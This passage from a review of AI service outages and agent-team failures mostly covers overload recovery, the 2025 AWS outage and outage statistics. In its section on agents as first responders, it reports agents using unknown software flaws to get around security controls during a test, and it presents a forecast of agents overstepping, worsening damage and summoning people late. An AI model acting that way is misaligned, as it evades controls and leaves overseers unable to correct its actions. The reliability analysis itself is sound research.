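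Forwarding the conversation history to a backup provider can make the overload worse, because the backup has none of it in its cache. Lu and colleagues estimate that caching a conversation cuts the work of reading a prompt by a factor of up to 50. Agents with long histories could therefore overload a backup that easily handles the same number of ordinary requests. The conversations in *ContinuityBench* had only 7 to 11 messages, too few to test this.

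### What to restore first

The remedies have been through very different kinds of tests.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Limit retries, or attach them to running attempts | Real engine, three models |
| Limit the queue, or serve the newest first | Real engine, one model |
| End the sessions left over from a surge | Real engine, one comparison |
| Cut new arrivals after a collapse | Simulations |
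| Start controlled admission after a collapse | Simulation |
| Handle new requests before retries | Argument from a formal model |
| Shared circuit breaker for switching providers | Recommended only |

Together, these studies suggest restoring a model service stuck in overload in this order: cut demand, add capacity if still needed, rebuild the cache, then readmit work in steps. No study compared this order with another.

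Cutting demand at the support desk would mean turning off automatic retries, holding new conversations and suspending most of those in progress. Suspending conversations is safer than ending them, because if one is ended after the agent sends a payment but before it records it, a new copy of the agent might pay the customer again.

Extra capacity helps less while the loop is running. In the example with three retries, raising capacity from 100 to 150 requests a second would still leave it far below the demand of 320. If the desk instead cut new requests to 20 a second, total demand would be at most 80, so the queue would shrink even at the original capacity. New servers also start with empty caches, so they must recompute long conversations before they can help with them.

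Rebuilding the cache can be quick if few agents compete for it. The H100 system normally had about 42 active sessions and could process about 31,000 prompt tokens a second. At the median prompt length, recomputing all 42 conversations would take about 35 seconds. But about 80 conversations of that length would reach twice the size of the cache, the point at which the collapse began. Readmitting every waiting agent at once could therefore cause another failure.

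The desk could readmit a few conversations at a time, as grid operators add load in blocks. Before each step, it should check that answers arrive on time and that most prompt text is still being read from the service's cache. The limit on retries should stay until the backlog clears, since the backlog can act as another surge.

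## Outages and failures recorded in deployed systems

On the night of 19 October 2025, a database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost its entry in the internet's address system. AWS restored the entry in under three hours, but customers had trouble for more than fourteen. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives times for each stage, showing how the failure spread and the order in which engineers restored services. It covers the kind of services that agents depend on, but not agents themselves.

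### An empty address record

Programs find the DynamoDB database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of these addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the lists.

Just before the outage, one Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied the latest. The first Enactor then replaced that list with its own, which was now older, because its earlier check was out of date. The second Enactor, which was clearing away old lists, deleted the one now in use. This left the database with no addresses, and the missing list also stopped every Enactor from applying a new one. Running three Enactors did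 not prevent the failure, because it was caused by how they interacted.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | New connections to the database fail |
| 00:38 | Engineers trace the fault to the address record |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key internal tools |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the addresses, but new servers still won't start |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of the launch system |
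| 05:28 | New servers start again, many without a working network connection |
| 09:36 | Engineers turn off the automatic removal of load-balancing capacity |
| 10:36 | New servers get their network settings on time |
| 11:23 | Engineers begin to relax the limits on incoming work |
| 13:50 | Server launches are back to normal |
| 14:09 | Engineers turn automatic removal back on |

### Why new servers would not start

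Customers' existing virtual servers kept running throughout. To start new ones, AWS uses a program that holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it by checking the machine every few minutes. The checks needed the database, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage, and machines without a lease couldn't take new servers.

When the database came back online, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. The retry loop in overloaded model services is similar. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues. The program then recovered every lease in about 75 minutes.

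That moved the overload to the program that sends network settings to new servers. The program now had hours of delayed changes to process, and it fell behind for most of the morning.

Engineers cut demand, cleared the queues and then reopened the system in steps, much as load tests of model services suggest. The recovery from the outage shows that this order can work on a very large system, though there is no comparison with another order.

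### Healthy machines out of service

The late network settings also caused wrong results in the health checks for AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. Healthy new machines failed one check and passed the next, so they kept leaving and rejoining service. This overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle by turning off automatic removal. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity this mechanism can remove, similar to the cap suggested earlier for automatically stopping agents.

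AWS's customer support site moved to a different region as planned but locked out legitimate customers. The site was designed to bypass an account-checking component if calls to it failed, but the component returned invalid responses instead. A fallback designed for a component that stops responding may not protect against one that returns wrong data.

Some failures created extra repairs. When login credentials expired on certain data-analysis clusters, automation tried to replace the machines, but the replacements needed new servers. AWS finished restoring these clusters at 04:05 the next morning, more than 25 hours after the database recovered. Sharkey and colleagues included this kind of link, in which a missed deadline creates a new job, in their restoration model.

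Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, was short of machines, so engineers slowed its background jobs to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer.

### How often model services fail

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. The median incident took 46 to 79 minutes to resolve, depending on the service. For the main chatbots and developer services of OpenAI and Anthropic, the median time between incidents was about two days. More than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day.

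Finding the cause of an outage can take much longer than fixing it. In a ChatGPT outage in April 2024, engineers took 2 hours and 43 minutes to identify the fault and 10 minutes to apply a fix. The investigation was unusually long, as the average for ChatGPT was about 40 minutes.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a larger registry that runs from January 2025 to October 2026. The table covers disruptions that affected developers and lasted one to 24 hours.

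| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
| All 17 model providers | 709 | 2,587 | 3.6 hours |

In about 14% of the hours Wu studied, at least one of the 17 providers had a disruption. Many of these disruptions were partial, and a company that diligently reports small problems will look worse than one that doesn't.

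User complaints suggest that outages have risen sharply. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites Ookla's counts for four major AI apps. Days when an app received more than ten times its median number of complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. If the median covers the whole period, user growth would explain part of the increase.

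### Whether services fail together

Services from one provider often fail together. Chu and colleagues found that when one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the other two had more than an 80% chance of having one the same day. OpenAI's services were better separated, and 58% of its incidents affected only one service. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that several Claude models produced errors at the same time in late August. Switching to another model from the same provider is therefore a weak fallback.

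Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different providers and suggested using one provider as a backup for another, but their counts leave some doubt. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with about 11% of all days. Both services fail more often on weekdays, which would explain some of the overlap, and seven days are too few to show whether their outages are correlated.

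Two providers may also depend on the same cloud company. Among the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry, 27% came from a cloud service the provider depended on, 20% from new releases or configuration changes, and 19% from overload. But providers gave no cause in 95% of their reports. If that share holds for the 709 disruptions in the table, these percentages are based on only about 35 cases.

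*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) also found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the program that runs the model, and operations. Both studies had access to internal records and describe causes inside the provider, so they don't show what happened to customers' agents.

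### What happens to software that depends on a model

Wu measured some effects on customers by studying programs that trade automatically on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by about a third (95% confidence interval 8% to 51%). Programs already running made arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets, at almost exactly their usual rate.

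This is probably because developers use AI to write these programs, which then run without it. A support desk could likewise have a model help write a fixed rule for simple refunds in advance. The rule would keep working during an outage.

Wu's hourly analysis of outages across all 17 providers found no clear fall in new releases, although there was one during OpenAI's outages. Trades that sell off the collateral behind risky loans became much rarer during outages, and Wu does not explain why. The trading programs are not agents, so the study shows where software depends on AI but not how a failure spreads among agents.

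Some outages in 2026 affected agents. On 3 September, OpenAI recorded elevated errors across ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, according to Notebookcheck. But no provider appears to have published an account of how a 2026 outage affected its customers' agent teams from one agent to the next.

### Two models withdrawn by government order

A model can also become unavailable without a technical fault. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on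 1 July.

This was a common shock to every agent that used the models, so running copies in several data centres would not have helped. It also lasted far longer than an ordinary outage, and would fall outside Wu's 709 disruptions, which exclude anything over 24 hours.

The shutdown was a mild test, partly because Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order also came only three days after launch, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), so many operators had probably not yet moved important work to the new models and could return to their old settings. Losing a model after a year of use would be harder, because operators would have adapted their instructions, tools and checks to it.

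There seems to be no public record of how users' agents fell back to other models, including how many switched, which models they used or whether their work got worse. There is also no evidence that the switch overloaded other models, so the case shows that the agents shared a dependency but not that the failure cascaded.

### Failures inside agent teams

Outage records cover only the provider's service. The best-known source on failures inside agent teams is MAST, a classification that Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They developed it by studying 150 traces, or step-by-step records of what a team did, and then used a language model to help label more than 1,600. The traces came from teams built with seven software frameworks, which worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks.

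| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning |
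| Checking the task | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the three categories accounted for 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an earlier version based on about 200 traces.

The MAST traces are annotated runs on test tasks, not outages. The runs used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, which are much older than today's, so the percentages may no longer hold. Each trace has a yes-or-no label for every failure type, which shows that two failures occurred in one run but not whether one caused the other. MAST supports the claim that agent teams fail in ways that a service monitor would miss, but it can't be used to measure cascades.

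*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category, but some labels were extremely rare, including sycophancy, in which an agent agrees too readily. The rarity of sycophancy is mild evidence against deference as a common cause of failure, although annotators may find it hard to tell deference from honest agreement.

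The teams in MAST also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different owners and keep their information private. Some of their failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Some failures in MAST, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own history.

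There is less evidence from production systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in deployed agents, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. These incidents show that the triggers for overload occur in practice, but not that failures spread from one team of agents to another.

### Repair tools that need the system they repair

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other. Facebook had programmed its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, since this normally meant that a server had a bad connection. This time they all withdrew at once, so users could no longer find Facebook's services and engineers lost many of the internal tools they needed for the repair. Staff had to enter the data centres in person,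 where security measures slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours.

The rule was sensible for a single server but failed when every server applied it at once. A faulty monitor shared by many agents poses the same danger.

AWS (2021) described similar dependencies in its account of an outage that December. Its monitoring, internal DNS and authorisation services ran on an internal network. A fault in such a network can hide the problem from engineers and also block their access. In the 2025 outage, engineers repaired key internal tools 70 minutes before they restored the database's addresses. The tools had no direct value to customers, but AWS reports that repairing them unblocked the rest of the recovery. This case supports the recommendation from the scheduling models to repair shared prerequisites first.

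### AI agents as first responders

An agent that responds to incidents adds another dependency, because it needs a working model service. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, raises a different concern in response to Boris Tane, a software engineer who proposes that agents handle alerts first and call a person only for problems they can't solve.

Hochstein expects AI agents to fix many incidents. A controller has to be complex enough to handle the range of states a system can enter. Language models have that flexibility, but it also makes their behaviour harder for people to understand. He predicts an incident in which agents fail to recognise their limits, make the damage worse and bring in people late. Those people would then have to work out the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents kept making changes.

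This is a forecast, not a recorded case. As evidence, Hochstein cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents used unknown software flaws to get around security controls, which also affected the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can pursue a goal in unexpected ways, but it happened during a cybersecurity test, not a repair. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly warns that an agent may build further actions on its first mistake.

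In the 2025 AWS outage, automatic health checks kept taking healthy capacity out of service until engineers turned the mechanism off, a simpler version of what Hochstein fears. The engineers could do this because the mechanism was ordinary software with a known switch. An operator who lets agents make repairs needs an equally reliable way to stop them, outside the agents' control, and a complete log of their actions.

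Better tests would help to settle the disagreement. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM researchers to apply MAST to agents doing incident-response tasks, because existing tests typically give only a success rate. A success rate doesn't show whether a failed agent left an outage unchanged or made it worse, the difference that matters most to Hochstein's argument.

### What incident reports omit

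Most reports are too brief for a reader to reconstruct a cascade. Only about 6% of those in Chu and colleagues' data came with a later analysis of the incident. One entry from July 2025, OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), has just two notices, one saying that the company was investigating and the other that all services had recovered. Longer accounts are a selective sample, since AWS promises them only for events with broad and significant effects on customers.

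*MAESTRO* found that faulty runs by agent teams often finish without an error signal, so a status page would count their wrong answers as normal service. Providers also can't see most of what happens after a failure, such as whether a customer's agent stopped, switched models or passed a bad answer to another agent.

No documented case appears to show two layers of agents causing each other to fail. The AWS outage comes closest among ordinary services, but its failures spread mainly in one direction, from the database to server launches, network settings and load balancers. The feedback loops that prolonged the outage each ran within a single system.

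The AWS outage may have involved a feedback loop. Late network settings caused false health-check failures, which led AWS to shut down some servers. Shutting down servers creates more network changes to process, so this could have lengthened the backlog that caused the false failures, though AWS does not report that it did. To establish such a loop between agents, investigators would need timed records from both layers, including the messages and model calls that passed between them. Few organisations have connected enough agents for such a failure to occur, so the lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that large networks would be safe.
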